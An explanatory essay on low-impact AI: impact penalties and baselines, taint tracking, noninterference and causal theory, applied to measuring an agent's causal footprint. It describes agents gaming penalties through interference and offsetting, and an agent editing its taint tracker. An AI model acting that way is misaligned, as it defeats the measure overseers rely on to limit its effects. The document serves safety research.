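# Taint tracking and information-flow control as measures of an AI agent's causal footprint

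## What is an agent's causal footprint, and why penalize it?

An AI agent's causal footprint is the set of objects and states in its environment that its actions brought about or changed. An agent here is any AI system that acts on its surroundings in a series of steps, such as a robot in a room or a language model that runs commands on a computer. Since at least 2015, AI safety researchers have looked for ways to keep this footprint small, usually through an impact penalty, which lowers the agent's reward in proportion to some measure of its effects on the world. Taint tracking developed separately, in computer security. It labels data and follows the labels as programs copy the data and compute with it. Security engineers use it to find out where a secret went or what an untrusted input reached. It could in principle also show which parts of a system an agent's actions have reached, and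 a designer could then penalize the agent for each one.

### Side effects and the penalty

In the usual example of a side effect, an engineer rewards a robot for crossing a room as fast as it can, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The reward function, the rule that turns what happens into a score, contains nothing about vases, so the robot walks into the vase and breaks it. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, defined a side effect as an impact on the environment that the agent does not need for its objective. Breaking the vase fits this definition because the robot could have gone around it. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares this with an agent that makes an omelette. Breaking eggs is as irreversible as breaking a vase, but the agent has to break them to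 make the omelette.

An engineer could add the vase to the reward function, then everything else in the room. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, pointed out that this list has to grow with the agent's power, since a more powerful agent has more ways to do damage. Designers may also discover mistakes in the list too late. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, described a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because of an error in its reward. The designers can fix the error immediately, but the equipment stays broken. A general penalty on change requires less foresight. Unlike a ban, it also lets the agent make a change when the reward is high enough. Krakovna and colleagues noted that a ban on irreversible acts would stop an agent from breaking eggs to make an omelette, however high the reward.

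The penalty enters the reward by subtraction. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, gave a general form that covers most proposals. In words it reads:

reward = task reward − λ × d(actual state, baseline state)

The baseline is the state the designer chooses for comparison, usually the outcome of a hypothetical course of events such as the agent doing nothing. The function d measures how far the actual state is from the baseline, and λ (lambda), a non-negative number, sets the penalty per unit of change. Suppose the robot loses 0.1 points by detouring around the vase, a broken vase counts as one unit of change, and λ is 0.5. Walking through the vase would save 0.1 points but incur a penalty of 0.5, so the robot takes the detour. If an omelette earns 10 points and two broken eggs count as two units, the penalty is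 1 point and the agent makes the omelette. At λ = 20, the penalty would be 40 points, and the agent would leave the eggs in the box.

No theory gives the right value of λ. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna advised starting with a value so high that the agent does nothing, then lowering it until the agent does something useful. She warned that lowering it in large steps might skip the range in which the agent is both useful and careful. Armstrong and Levinstein used a formula of the same form, U = u − μR. They required the task term u to have an upper limit, while the penalty term R has none, so that no amount of success could outweigh unlimited impact.

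### Choosing a baseline

Penalizing an agent for every departure from the world's starting state, which looks like the natural baseline, gives it a reason to prevent changes that would happen without it, such as clock hands moving or people eating their lunch. Krakovna and colleagues called this interference and illustrated it with a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Under a starting-state baseline, the agent can gain by taking the dish off the belt before the customer gets it. Something similar occurred in the game environment of *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), where the penalty gave agents an incentive to destroy newly generated patterns and so bring the board back towards its initial layout.

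Most recent work therefore uses one of two baselines that involve inaction, according to Lindner and colleagues. The first, called the inaction baseline, is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in both the baseline and the real world, so the agent receives no penalty. This baseline causes problems when the agent's task is to change what would have happened. Suppose the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt that would have carried it to destruction. The vase would be broken in the baseline, so the agent is penalized for as long as it stays intact. The agent can reduce this penalty by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt. Researchers call this offsetting.

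Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to remove that incentive. At each step, it compares the result of the agent's action with the result of doing nothing for that one step. The agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase, when it does so, and afterwards the rescued vase is part of the baseline. An immediate comparison can miss delayed effects, because a vase that the agent has just placed on a belt is still whole. The usual remedy is to simulate what happens after each option, with the agent idle from then on, and compare the outcomes.

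Both baselines have problems. Krakovna moved away from the stepwise version because once an agent opens the front door to go shopping, the open door becomes the default, so closing it earns no credit and may even be penalized. Lindner and colleagues pointed out that an agent driving a car on a highway would crash if it did nothing.

After choosing a baseline, the designer has to choose d, and two measures dominate. Relative reachability measures how much less reachable the possible states of the world are, on average, than under the baseline. Attainable utility preservation measures how much an action changes, in either direction, the agent's ability to score well on a set of auxiliary goals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to language-model agents. It replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several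 overseers, which may be smaller models, and adds up how far each overseer's score for a proposed action differs from its score for a cautious baseline action. During use, it also raises λ after harmful outcomes and lowers it after safe ones. This penalty does not require a toy world with a known set of states, but it still compares the proposed action with one that the agent did not take.

### Two senses of "cause"

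That comparison relies on a particular view of causation. The philosopher Ned Hall argued in *Two Concepts of Causation* that the word "cause" covers two relations between events. One is counterfactual dependence, in which event E would not have happened without event C. The other is causal production, in which C helps bring about E through a connected chain of processes. The two usually occur together, so people seldom notice the difference. Hall's argument rests on cases where one occurs without the other.

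Production and dependence can each occur without the other. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and smashes it. Her throw produces the breaking, but the breaking does not depend on it, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later. In another of Hall's examples, Suzy flies a bombing mission, and Billy, in a second plane, shoots down an enemy pilot who would otherwise have shot her down. The bombing depends on Billy's action, but his action does not produce it, because no process runs from his guns to the target. Hall called this pattern double prevention, because Billy prevented something that would have prevented the bombing. Later events can also depend on a failure to act, although on Hall's account an omission cannot produce anything.

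Detecting production requires different knowledge from detecting dependence. For Hall, production is local and intrinsic. It runs through an unbroken sequence of intermediate events, and the character of the process, together with the laws of nature, determines whether it has this causal structure. A backup that plays no part in the process, such as Billy's rock, can't change that. But a backup can change whether the effect depends on the cause, so testing for dependence requires a model of what would have happened otherwise. Hall was more confident in the distinction than in his detailed analysis of production, which he offered as speculative and limited to deterministic laws.

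Existing impact penalties measure dependence. On AXRP, Krakovna described imagining a world in which the agent does nothing, and said that "any difference from that world is considered to be caused by the agent". *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, likewise defines a low-impact action as one that makes little difference compared with what would otherwise happen. The starting-state baseline is a partial exception because it compares the present with the past, but since it ignores what would have happened anyway, it gives the agent a reason to interfere with changes it didn't cause.

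Whether an agent caused an effect then depends heavily on which alternative the designer compares its action with. *Did I do that?* (2021), a paper on finding the effects that a learning agent controlled, gives the example of an agent standing next to a box. If any alternative action may serve for comparison, the agent has a causal effect on the box because it could have pushed it and did not, but there is no such effect if the alternative is doing nothing.

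Comparison with inaction also has a flaw: as with Suzy's bottle, it can miss an agent's contribution when another agent would have produced the same result. *Low impact*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, describes two AI systems that share a task, each ready to take over all of it if the other stops. Each can reason that its own inaction would change almost nothing, so each has a measured impact near zero, even though together they may transform the world. The article credits this observation to Stuart Armstrong. A measure of production would avoid this particular problem, because each system did carry out its share of the task.

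### The proposal

The idea under examination is to base the penalty on production. Software marks everything that the agent's actions produced, the marks spread as other programs use the marked data, and the agent pays for the size of the marked set, the collection of all objects that carry its mark:

reward = task reward − λ × (number of objects in the marked set)

The formula has no baseline. It counts marks in the actual world, without simulating a world in which the agent stayed idle. The designer must still choose λ and decide when to count. If the penalty covers the whole marked set at every step, the agent keeps losing points for an early action, much as it does for the rescued vase under the inaction baseline. Applying the penalty once per object, when the object is first marked, avoids this.

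Nobody seems to have published this proposal in full. It joins two bodies of work that have had little to do with each other. The penalty comes from the research on side effects described above. The marks come from research on information-flow control, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes as reasoning about flows across a system "by tagging the provenance of objects". Designers of language-model agents have begun to use such tags to enforce security policy, such as stopping an agent from sending private data to a stranger, but not to lower an agent's reward.

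The closest precedent in work on side effects is a sentence in *Low impact*, which considers telling an agent to minimize the number of variables it causally affects. The article rejects the idea in that form because every action affects everything in its future. Even the twitch of a thumb has some minute gravitational influence on distant atoms. All actions therefore receive the same maximal penalty, so the penalty doesn't favour one over another. The idea looks more workable on computers, where files are discrete and an operating system can observe which program reads or writes them. But *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem called "label creep", in which security labels only accumulate as they spread through a system and progressively limit what it can usefully do.

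No published experiment appears to have trained an agent on a penalty of this kind. Several projects from 2026 come near it from different directions:

- The SABENCH benchmark, introduced in *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), tests language-model agents that use software tools. It counts as collateral damage every write that falls outside an explicit list of authorized ones, including writes in runs where the agent completed its task.
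- *Agent-Diff* (2026) takes snapshots of an isolated copy of services such as Slack and Google Calendar before and after each of 224 tasks. The difference between snapshots can reveal changes to unrelated resources.
- *Software World Models* (2026) trains a language model to forecast the "blast set" of a code change, roughly the other code that the change will affect. Forecasts remain weak where the dependency is hidden. On real libraries, information about how other code used the changed element raised the score from 0.142 to 0.198 on a scale that ends at 1.

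SABENCH and *Agent-Diff* grade an agent's conduct, and the blast-set model learns to predict consequences. None of them trains an agent with a penalty for what it marked. Any evidence about such a penalty has to come from the two parent literatures, and applying it to an agent's footprint is an inference.

Suppose a maintenance agent works on a server that holds 1,000 files. Its task is to fix a fault in the build script, which the server runs every night to turn source code into finished programs. The agent edits that one script and stops. That night the build runs, as it would have anyway, and rewrites 60 output files. Of these, 57 are byte-identical to the versions they replace, and three differ. The build also writes one log, which records the changes.

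Suppose the repair earns 1 point and the penalty λ is 0.01 per object. If marks pass from the edited script to everything the build writes, 62 objects are marked (the script, the 60 output files and the log). The penalty is 0.62, so the agent keeps 0.38 points. If the designer instead counts the files that differ from what they would have been had the agent done nothing, there are five (the script, three outputs and the log), and the penalty is 0.05. At λ = 0.02, the penalty for the 62 marked objects is 1.24 points. This is more than the repair earns, so an agent that maximizes its reward does not make the repair.

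The 57 identical files account for the whole difference between the two counts. The edited script produced these files, but their contents would have been the same without the edit, so they are cases of production without dependence. Whether taint tracking marks them depends on its rules for passing labels from a script to the process that runs it, and from that process to the files it writes.

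## How does taint tracking mark what an agent's actions produce?

Those rules come from dynamic taint analysis, which tracks taint while a program runs. A tracker labels values that enter the program from a chosen source, then checks whether any labeled values reach chosen points, called sinks.

Newsome and Song's *Dynamic Taint Analysis for Automatic Detection, Analysis, and Signature Generation of Exploits* (2005) describes TaintCheck, an early tracker built to detect attacks on programs that receive data from a network. Its source is network data, and its main sinks are instructions that jump to another place in the program. A program normally takes jump addresses from its own code, so an address derived from network data usually means that an attacker has redirected the program.

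Trackers keep their labels in shadow memory, a second store with an entry for each location in ordinary memory. TaintCheck gives every byte a four-byte shadow entry, which is empty if the byte is clean and otherwise points to a record of where the data came from. An engineer can follow a chain of these records back to the original input. *TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2010) tracked private data on Android phones with a 32-bit tag beside each variable. Each bit stands for one source, such as the phone's location or its address book, so a value can carry up to 32 labels. A footprint measure could use the bits to tell agents apart. Newer designs also build the labels into hardware. The processor in *KingsGuard* (2026) has a taint bit for each register and fetches the label from shadow memory whenever it loads data from ordinary memory.

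### The propagation rules

Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley, in *All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis* (2010), wrote the rules down for a small programming language. Every value becomes a pair ⟨v, t⟩, where v is the ordinary value and t is T (tainted) or F (clean). Everything starts clean, and a typical policy then works as follows:

- A value from the source gets T, and a constant in the program gets F.
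- The result of an arithmetic operation on two values gets t₁ ∨ t₂, so it is tainted if either of them is.
- An assignment x := e gives x the label of e and discards the label x had before.
- Reading or writing memory involves a label tₐ for the address and a label tᵥ for the value. The tainted-value policy passes on tᵥ alone, and the tainted-address policy passes on tₐ ∨ tᵥ.

The following program uses all of these rules. Suppose the agent outputs 2 and memory cell 12 already holds a clean 40.

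```
1  x := agent_output()
2  y := x + 5
3  store(10, y)        # write y into cell 10
4  z := load(10 + x)   # read cell 12
5  x := 0
6  store(10, x)
```

| Line | Effect | Marked set, tainted-value policy | Marked set, tainted-address policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x becomes 2 | x | x |
| 2 | y becomes 7 | x, y | x, y |
| 3 | cell 10 becomes 7 | x, y, cell 10 | x, y, cell 10 |
| 4 | z becomes 40 | x, y, cell 10 | x, y, z, cell 10 |
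| 5 | x becomes 0 | y, cell 10 | y, z, cell 10 |
| 6 | cell 10 becomes 0 | y | y, z |

Lines 5 and 6 clear labels by overwriting marked values with clean ones. Schwartz and colleagues' assignment rule replaces the old label, so a variable can become clean again, even though they remark that the analysis only ever adds taint. Under TaintCheck's explicit rule, the destination is tainted if and only if some byte of the source data is. Clearing affects the penalty. Under the tainted-value policy, three locations carry a mark at some point but only one does at the end, so a penalty on first marking counts three objects, while a penalty on the final set counts one.

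The policies give different results for line 4, where the agent's output determined which cell was read but did not supply its contents. In security, each policy has a known weakness. An attacker who controls a table index can steer a program to any clean value in memory, and the tainted-value policy misses this. The tainted-address policy catches it but would also raise an alarm on nearly every run of tcpdump, a network tool that uses the first byte of each packet to look up a printing routine.

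When measuring an agent's footprint, the address matters most for writes. If an agent copies a clean file into a new folder, it supplies only the destination, so the copy would be clean under the tainted-value policy even though the agent created it.

Even simple arithmetic can cause over-tainting. Programs for common processors often set a register to zero by taking its exclusive-or with itself. The result is always zero, but the arithmetic rule marks it if the register was marked before. TaintCheck treats this instruction as a special case and clears the label, but it does not detect longer sequences of instructions that always give the same result. The rules can also under-taint because they miss implicit flow, in which data affects a result by determining which branch the program takes.

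### Reversing the direction

Security tools mark data that needs watching and check for it at a few places, called sinks. TaintDroid checks at the phone's network connection. In a test of 30 popular apps, it flagged 105 connections that carried private data, and Enck and colleagues judged 37 of them clearly legitimate. Half of the apps sent the user's location to advertising servers. *AOHP* (2026), a version of Android for AI agents, also marks sensitive data and checks it before an agent displays, stores or sends it.

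A footprint measure labels the agent's outputs, such as its commands, the files it writes and the messages it sends. It then counts those labels throughout the environment, so every object is in effect a sink.

The accuracy figures from security are therefore of little use for judging a footprint count. TaintCheck produced no false alarms when Newsome and Song replayed 158,855 queries to a university name server. *Mystra* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Shar, a tracker for JavaScript and Python programs, which raised no false alarms on 141 packages whose known flaws had been repaired. Both tests counted alarms at sinks. A wrong mark that never reaches a sink does no harm in a security tool, but it adds to a footprint penalty.

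In one of its harder tests, Shar marked some data it should not have and lost track of other data. The test program was n8n, a workflow platform with 8,772 source files. When a library merged objects, marks spread from the user's data to unrelated descriptive text, causing two false alarms. The attack also stored its data in a database and read it back later. Shar tracked the data into the database but could not connect it to the later read.

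The rule for constants needs changing too. TaintCheck treats constants as clean because they come from the program's source code or the compiler, which a network attacker didn't write. An agent, however, may well write code. If it adds the line `port = 8080` to a script, that number is the agent's output, and anything computed from it should carry the mark. A footprint tracker therefore has to give each constant the label of the file it came from.

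### The algorithm in a simulator

In a simulator, the environment is a set of variables and a set of rules that update them. The tracker needs one extra bit per variable. The version below charges the agent once for each variable, when it is first found marked:

```
mark[v] := false for every variable v
counted := empty set

at each step:
    for each variable v that the agent's action sets:
        state[v] := the agent's value
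        mark[v]  := true
    for each rule v := f(u1, ..., uk) that applies:
        state[v] := f(state[u1], ..., state[uk])
        mark[v]  := mark[u1] or ... or mark[uk]
    new     := every v with mark[v] true that is not in counted
    reward  := task reward − λ × size of new
    counted := counted together with new
```

When a rule updates a variable v, v's new label combines the labels of the rule's inputs. This can spread labels or clear them, since v becomes clean if all the inputs are clean. A variable that no rule updates keeps its label.

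To use this algorithm, the programmer must add code that records what each update rule reads and writes. This is easy if the simulator consists of many small rules, but many simulators have one large function that takes the whole old state and returns the whole new one. If the tracker records only that function's inputs and outputs, it must treat every part of the new state as dependent on every part of the old one, so a single action marks the entire environment.

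How the programmer writes a rule can also affect whether an effect gets marked. Suppose a robot walks into a vase. A physics simulator computes the vase's new velocity from the robot's momentum, so the mark passes to the vase. A simpler simulator might contain the rule "if the robot is on the vase's square, set `broken` to true". The robot's position only determines whether this rule applies, and the value `true` is an unmarked constant, so the broken vase stays unmarked.

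### The algorithm on a real computer

A real computer has no list of update rules, but its operating system handles every request by a process (a running program) to open a file or start another process. A coarse tracker can work at that level:

```
the agent starts process p:      mark[p] := true
p starts process q:              mark[q] := mark[p]
p runs a program or script f:    mark[p] := mark[p] or mark[f]
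p reads a file or message o:     mark[p] := mark[p] or mark[o]
p replaces all of o:             mark[o] := mark[p]
p changes part of o:             mark[o] := mark[o] or mark[p]
p deletes o:                     keep a record r of o; mark[r] := mark[p]
```

The penalty is the same as in the simulator, with files, messages and deletion records in place of variables. The deletion rule is necessary because a deleted file can't carry a label.

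These rules mark the 57 unchanged files in the server example. The nightly build runs the script that the agent edited, so the build process takes on the script's mark and keeps it until it ends. Everything it writes in that time gets the mark, even if the contents haven't changed. The marked set therefore has 62 files.

For this coarse version, an engineer has to instrument the operating system wherever processes start, read, write or exchange messages, and also wherever they share memory. Finer tracking requires changes inside the programs or the software that runs them, and its cost has varied widely:

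- TaintCheck runs a program in an emulator and adds code before every instruction that moves or computes data. Compressing a 15-megabyte package took 305 seconds instead of 8.2.
- TaintDroid modifies the interpreter that runs Android apps, which slowed a processor-heavy benchmark by about 14%. The interpreter cannot see inside native code, the parts of the system compiled directly for the processor. Enck and colleagues counted 2,844 native methods that apps could reach and had a general labelling rule that covered 913 of them. The others might lose marks.
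- Shar adds its tracking to the engine that runs JavaScript. Programs took 1.85 times as long as normal.

A tracker also has to keep labels after a program stops. TaintDroid stores one label per file in the file system. Shar loses the label when a program writes to a file, unless someone has supplied a rule that saves the label under the file's name and restores it when the file is read. Tracking and counting stop when data moves to another machine, unless that machine runs a compatible tracker.

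All of this assumes the agent cannot alter the tracker. TaintDroid relies on trusted system software, and its programming interface lets apps add labels but never clear them. An agent with full control of its computer could edit the shadow memory directly, so the tracker would have to run somewhere the agent cannot modify it.

### Bytes, files or processes

The count of 62 depends on two separate choices. The tracker labeled processes and whole files, and the penalty counted files. Suppose each of the 62 files is 50,000 bytes long, and the agent repaired the script by inserting a correct 20-byte network address, which the build copies into three output files and the log.

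| Labels attached to | Penalty counts | Marked |
|---|---|---|
| processes and whole files | files | 62 |
| processes and whole files | bytes | 3,100,000 |
| single bytes | files with any marked byte | 5 |
| single bytes | bytes | 100 |

If the measure counted processes, the nightly build would count as one, however many files it wrote. The designer has to choose λ again for each unit. At 0.01 points per byte, the penalty for the 100 bytes in the last row is 1 point, which cancels the whole reward for the repair, and the penalty for the 3.1 million bytes is 31,000 points. Counting bytes also penalizes copying a holiday video far more than changing a password file.

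The byte-level tracker marks the same five files that a comparison with inaction would count, because the build copies the address into its outputs. If the agent had instead repaired a condition in the script, the new text might have determined what the build did without appearing in the outputs, and the byte-level tracker could have marked only the script. Process-level labels would still have marked all 62 files.

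Coarse labels are sometimes safer than fine ones. TaintDroid keeps a single label for each array, so if a program stores a clean value in the first position and a private one in the second, a later read of the first position returns a marked value. It also keeps a single label for each message between apps, which Enck and colleagues chose for security. If each item had its own label, a malicious app could unpack the message in an unexpected way and obtain the data without its labels. The single label prevents this but can mark clean data as private. Android passes parts of the subscriber's identification number in such messages as ordinary settings, so Enck and colleagues switched off tracking of that number for their experiments.

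### Marks and conserved quantities

In 1984 the philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed that a process is causal if it can transmit a mark. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Processes* describes a mark as a change made at one point that persists at every later stage without further interference.

Salmon's usual example was a rotating spotlight in the middle of a round building. A red filter in the beam makes the light red all the way to the wall, so the travelling light is a causal process. The spot that sweeps around the wall is not a causal process, because a filter held against the wall can turn the spot red for a moment, but the spot becomes white again as it moves on. This fits the idea of causal production, in which a connected process runs from cause to effect.

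Salmon later gave up the definition, partly because of an objection from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright. Suppose someone fits a red lens to the lamp just before the spot reaches the filter on the wall. The spot stays red after passing the filter, but not because of the filter. To exclude this case, Salmon had to add that the spot would have stayed white without the filter, which brought in the counterfactuals he wanted to avoid. Froeyman, in *The Ontology of Causal Process Theories*, argues that the mark theory reduces to a counterfactual theory. Salmon (1994), in *Causality without Counterfactuals*, concluded that marks are useful for tracing causal processes, as radioactive tracers are, but do not define those processes.

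Taint labels are tracers in this sense. Cartwright's case is less of a problem for them, because only a secure tracker can write the agent's label. But unlike the red colour in the beam, a taint label does not persist on its own, and the tracker has to rewrite it at every operation. Salmon considered a similar case, in which someone runs along the wall holding a red filter in front of the spot. The spot stays red all the way round but is still not a causal process. A trail of taint labels is therefore only as reliable as the tracker's rules, and in the exclusive-or example a rule produces a false trail.

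A mark can also travel along a genuine causal process and have nothing to do with the result. The encyclopedia gives an example from the philosopher James Woodward, in which a billiard player chalks the white ball and then uses it to sink the black one. Causal processes connect the chalking to the sinking, but the chalking did not cause the sinking. Similarly, if an agent added a comment to the build script, process-level labels would mark every file the build writes, even though the build ignores comments.

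In *Wesley Salmon's Process Theory of Causality and the Conserved Quantity Theory* (1992), Dowe replaced marks with conserved quantities, such as momentum or electric charge, whose total stays the same over time. On this theory, two objects interact causally when they meet and exchange some of a conserved quantity. Salmon adopted a version of the theory and gave the example of a baseball and a nitrogen molecule hitting a window at almost the same moment. The molecule brought far too little momentum to account for that of the flying glass, but the ball brought enough, so the ball broke the window.

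Labels do not have to balance in this way. A program that copies a marked file a thousand times leaves 1,001 fully marked files. People who trace stolen bitcoin have tried both kinds of accounting. Suppose three stolen bitcoin and then seven clean ones enter the same account. The "poison" method copies the label, so all ten count as stolen. The "haircut" method conserves the stolen amount and marks each of the ten as 30% stolen. A post on Light Blue Touchpaper, a Cambridge security blog, reported that over thousands of blocks of transactions, poison blacklists millions of addresses and haircut spreads the taint too thinly to be useful. *Bitcoin Redux* (Anderson, Shumailov and colleagues, 2018) recommended a first-in, first-out rule from English case law, under which the first three bitcoin to leave the account count as the stolen ones.

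A conserved mark would not work as a simple footprint penalty. If each action released one unit of taint and the tracker divided it among everything the action produced, the total would be one unit whether the agent had changed one file or a thousand. First-in, first-out has no obvious equivalent for files, because copying a file does not use it up. In a physics simulator, the tracker could measure energy or momentum, but it would underrate actions that trigger large effects with little energy, such as pressing a button to open a dam. The number of copied labels grows with the reach of an action, but each label records only that something from the agent arrived, not how much difference it made.

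## What does noninterference say about an agent's effects?

Noninterference is a security property that holds when changing what one party does never changes what another observes. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced it in 1982, in *Security Policies and Security Models*. SRI, the research institute whose computer scientists developed the theory, says it gave a formal basis to military policies that separate users by clearance.

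### The definition

Goguen and Meseguer modelled a system as a state machine that starts in a state s₀. When user u gives command c in state s, the function do(s, u, c) gives the next state, and out(s, u) is what u sees in state s. Let w be any sequence of commands from various users, and let purge(w) be the same sequence with every command from group G deleted. As Purdue University's *Noninterference and Nondeducibility* presents the definition, G does not interfere with another group G′ if the members of G′ always see the same thing after w as after purge(w). Writing do*(s₀, w) for the state the system reaches by carrying out all of w:

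out(do*(s₀, w), u) = out(do*(s₀, purge(w)), u), for every w and every u in G′

Security researchers usually call the inputs from G "high" and the outputs to G′ "low", because they worry about secrets passing from users with high clearance to users with low clearance. When the definition is applied to an AI agent, the agent's actions are the high input and the rest of the environment is the low output. Everything else that enters the system, such as the time and the commands of human users, is low input. Noninterference then means that deleting all of the agent's actions would leave the rest of the environment unchanged, so the agent has no effect on it.

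Deleting the agent's commands amounts to using the inaction baseline. Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014), in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, used a version of the definition that compares any two input sequences i₁ and i₂:

if low(i₁) = low(i₂), then low(q(i₁)) = low(q(i₂))

Here q(i) is the system's output for input i, and low(·) discards the high part. In a deterministic system the two versions are equivalent. If deleting the agent's commands never changes anything, then every sequence of commands has the same result as no commands, so all sequences have the same result. The choice of baseline therefore doesn't affect whether an agent satisfies noninterference, but it does matter when the agent has some effect and the designer wants to know how large that effect is.

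Any useful agent has some effect. An agent that repairs a build script violates noninterference, and so does one that erases the disk, so noninterference alone does not distinguish a small footprint from a large one. A designer can still require it for part of the environment, for example by forbidding interference with the payroll system while leaving the agent free to change the build. For the rest of the environment, a penalty must be based on a quantity, such as the number of objects that differ or the leakage in bits.

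Noninterference guarantees now exist for language-model agents. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) describe a small programming language for agents and give a computer-checked proof of a noninterference theorem that covers every program written in it. Their theorem limits what untrusted data can do to the agent, whereas a footprint concerns what the agent does to everything else. They also found that real policies need an override, and gave programmers an explicit command for relabelling untrusted data as trusted. Other designers settle for explicit secrecy, a weaker property that ignores implicit flow.

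### Interference is causal effect

Tschantz and colleagues proved that interference is the same as a causal effect, as the computer scientist Judea Pearl defines it. They proved this to find out how Google used information about visitors to choose advertisements. McLean had already tried to bring causal factors into the theory of information flow in *Security Models and Information Flow*, and found their proper treatment "very tricky".

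Pearl represents a system as a set of equations, one for each variable that depends on others. To set a variable X to a value x, an analyst deletes X's own equation, puts the constant x in its place and leaves the other equations alone. With some other variables Z fixed at z, X has an effect on Y if there are two values x₁ and x₂ for which

distribution of Y when X := x₁ and Z := z ≠ distribution of Y when X := x₂ and Z := z

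Setting a variable by hand distinguishes cause from correlation. *Directed Information and Pearl's Causal Calculus* (Raginsky, 2011) gives the example of a message that passes through an encoder, a noisy channel and a decoder. The original and decoded messages are correlated, and correlation has no direction. But changing the original changes the decoded message, while replacing the decoder with one that always prints the same text leaves the original unchanged.

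To connect the two theories, Tschantz and colleagues gave each time step a variable for the high input, one for the low input and one for the low output. The system's behaviour determines the equation for the output. A system has probabilistic interference if changing its high inputs can change the distribution of its low outputs. The researchers proved that this happens exactly when, for some fixed sequence of low inputs, the high inputs have an effect on the low outputs. An agent therefore interferes if, under some possible course of other events, two different sequences of its actions would lead to different probabilities of outcomes in the world.

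Noninterference concerns counterfactual dependence, not production. In Hall's bombing example, Billy therefore interferes with the bombing, although his action does not produce it. In the rock-throwing example, if Billy's throw is held fixed, the bottle breaks whether or not Suzy throws, so the comparison shows no effect. She still counts as able to interfere, because the theorem covers every possible sequence of low inputs, including those in which Billy doesn't throw. But a penalty for what an agent did on one occasion has to use the inputs of that occasion, so it would miss her contribution.

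Comparing distributions can also hide a change. A Purdue University lecture gives the example of a stream cipher in which one high user writes a message, another supplies a random string, and a low user receives the two combined by exclusive-or. This is interference under the original definition, because the low user would have received different bits without the message. But the low user learns nothing from those bits, and the lecture suggests that noninterference may therefore be too strong. If the random string is instead treated as chance within the system, every message produces the same distribution of bits, so there is no interference under the probabilistic version. By the same reasoning, an agent that reshuffles a well-shuffled deck has no effect under that version, even though it moves nearly every card.

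The result also depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system. Google might pass a visitor's information to an advertiser, who then sends Google different advertisements to show. If the advertiser's messages are low inputs, the analyst has to hold them fixed, and the analysis misses this effect. Tschantz and colleagues therefore studied Google and its advertisers as one system. An agent that persuades an employee to delete a file poses the same problem. If the employee's commands are low inputs, the deletion does not count as the agent's effect, so the analyst has to include the employee in the system.

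### Causal graphs

When a designer knows which parts of a system feed into which, a causal graph can show what the agent might affect. Each node is a variable, an arrow from a to b means that a may influence b directly, and the arrows never form a loop. Researchers use a test called d-separation to decide from the graph alone whether two variables are independent once they hold a chosen set of other variables, Z, fixed. The test looks at every path between the two variables, including paths that run against the arrows. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Causality and Semantic Separation*, illustrate the three roles that a variable in the middle of a path can have:

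- **Mediator** (a → b → c). Finals season affects sales of bubble tea through the number of students on campus. Fixing the mediator blocks the path.
- **Confounder** (a ← b → c). A heavy courseload affects both caffeine consumption and grades. Fixing the confounder blocks the path.
- **Collider** (a → b ← c). Procrastination and test anxiety both affect exam grades. A collider blocks the path unless the analyst fixes it or something it influences. Among students with low grades, for example, those who did not procrastinate are more likely to have been anxious.

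Two variables are d-separated given a set of variables Z if every path between them is blocked. Zhang and colleagues found the rules for blocking unintuitive and proposed a definition closer to noninterference, called semantic separation. In their model, a function computes each variable from its parents in the graph and an unobserved term, which stands for all other influences. The analyst changes a variable u by altering only the unobserved terms of u or of upstream variables that can reach u without passing through Z. If this changes a variable in Z, the analyst restores it by altering terms upstream of that variable, and repeats this until every variable in Z has its old value. Two variables u and v are semantically separated if no such procedure can change v, whatever the functions are.

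A collider shows why the repairs are necessary. Suppose w is the exclusive-or of u and v, and the analyst holds w at 1. If u changes from 0 to 1, w becomes 0, and one way to restore it is to change v from 1 to 0. So u and v are not separated, even though neither influences the other.

Zhang and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that semantic separation and d-separation always coincide. If Z is empty, there is nothing to repair, and the definition is very close to classic noninterference. The variable u and those upstream of it act as the secret inputs, and v acts as the public output.

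A footprint measured by d-separation is too broad, because it includes variables that only share a cause with the agent's action. Suppose an alert prompts the agent to edit the build script and also triggers an email to the administrator. The edit and the email are not d-separated, because the alert causes both, but the agent did not cause the email. Pearl sets the agent's action by hand, which removes the arrows that lead into it. Raginsky shows that changing the action can then affect only variables downstream of it.

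Being downstream still means only that the influence would get through under some choice of functions. In the server example, process-level taint tracking marks 62 files, all of which are downstream of the agent's edit, so the graph gives the same count.

### Why one run is not enough

An analyst has to compare runs to find the files that really depend on the edit. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) explains why. A trace is the sequence of states in one run of a system. An analyst can check some policies on each trace separately, such as a rule that a program may not write to the network after reading a file. Checking noninterference takes more than one trace, because a trace that contains commands from the agent is acceptable only if the system also has a trace with no such commands and the same low events. Clarkson and Schneider call such a policy a hyperproperty because it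 applies to the whole set of a system's traces.

Suppose a log records that the agent entered the number 7 and that a file then contained a 7. The program might have copied the agent's number, or it might always write 7, and the log would be the same either way. A taint tracker can distinguish these cases because it follows the program's instructions, but it tracks only one run and has to estimate dependence from its propagation rules. According to *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020), no method can detect violations of noninterference precisely, whether by analysing the code beforehand or by monitoring it as it runs. Methods that enforce noninterference without false alarms all rely on running the program more than once.

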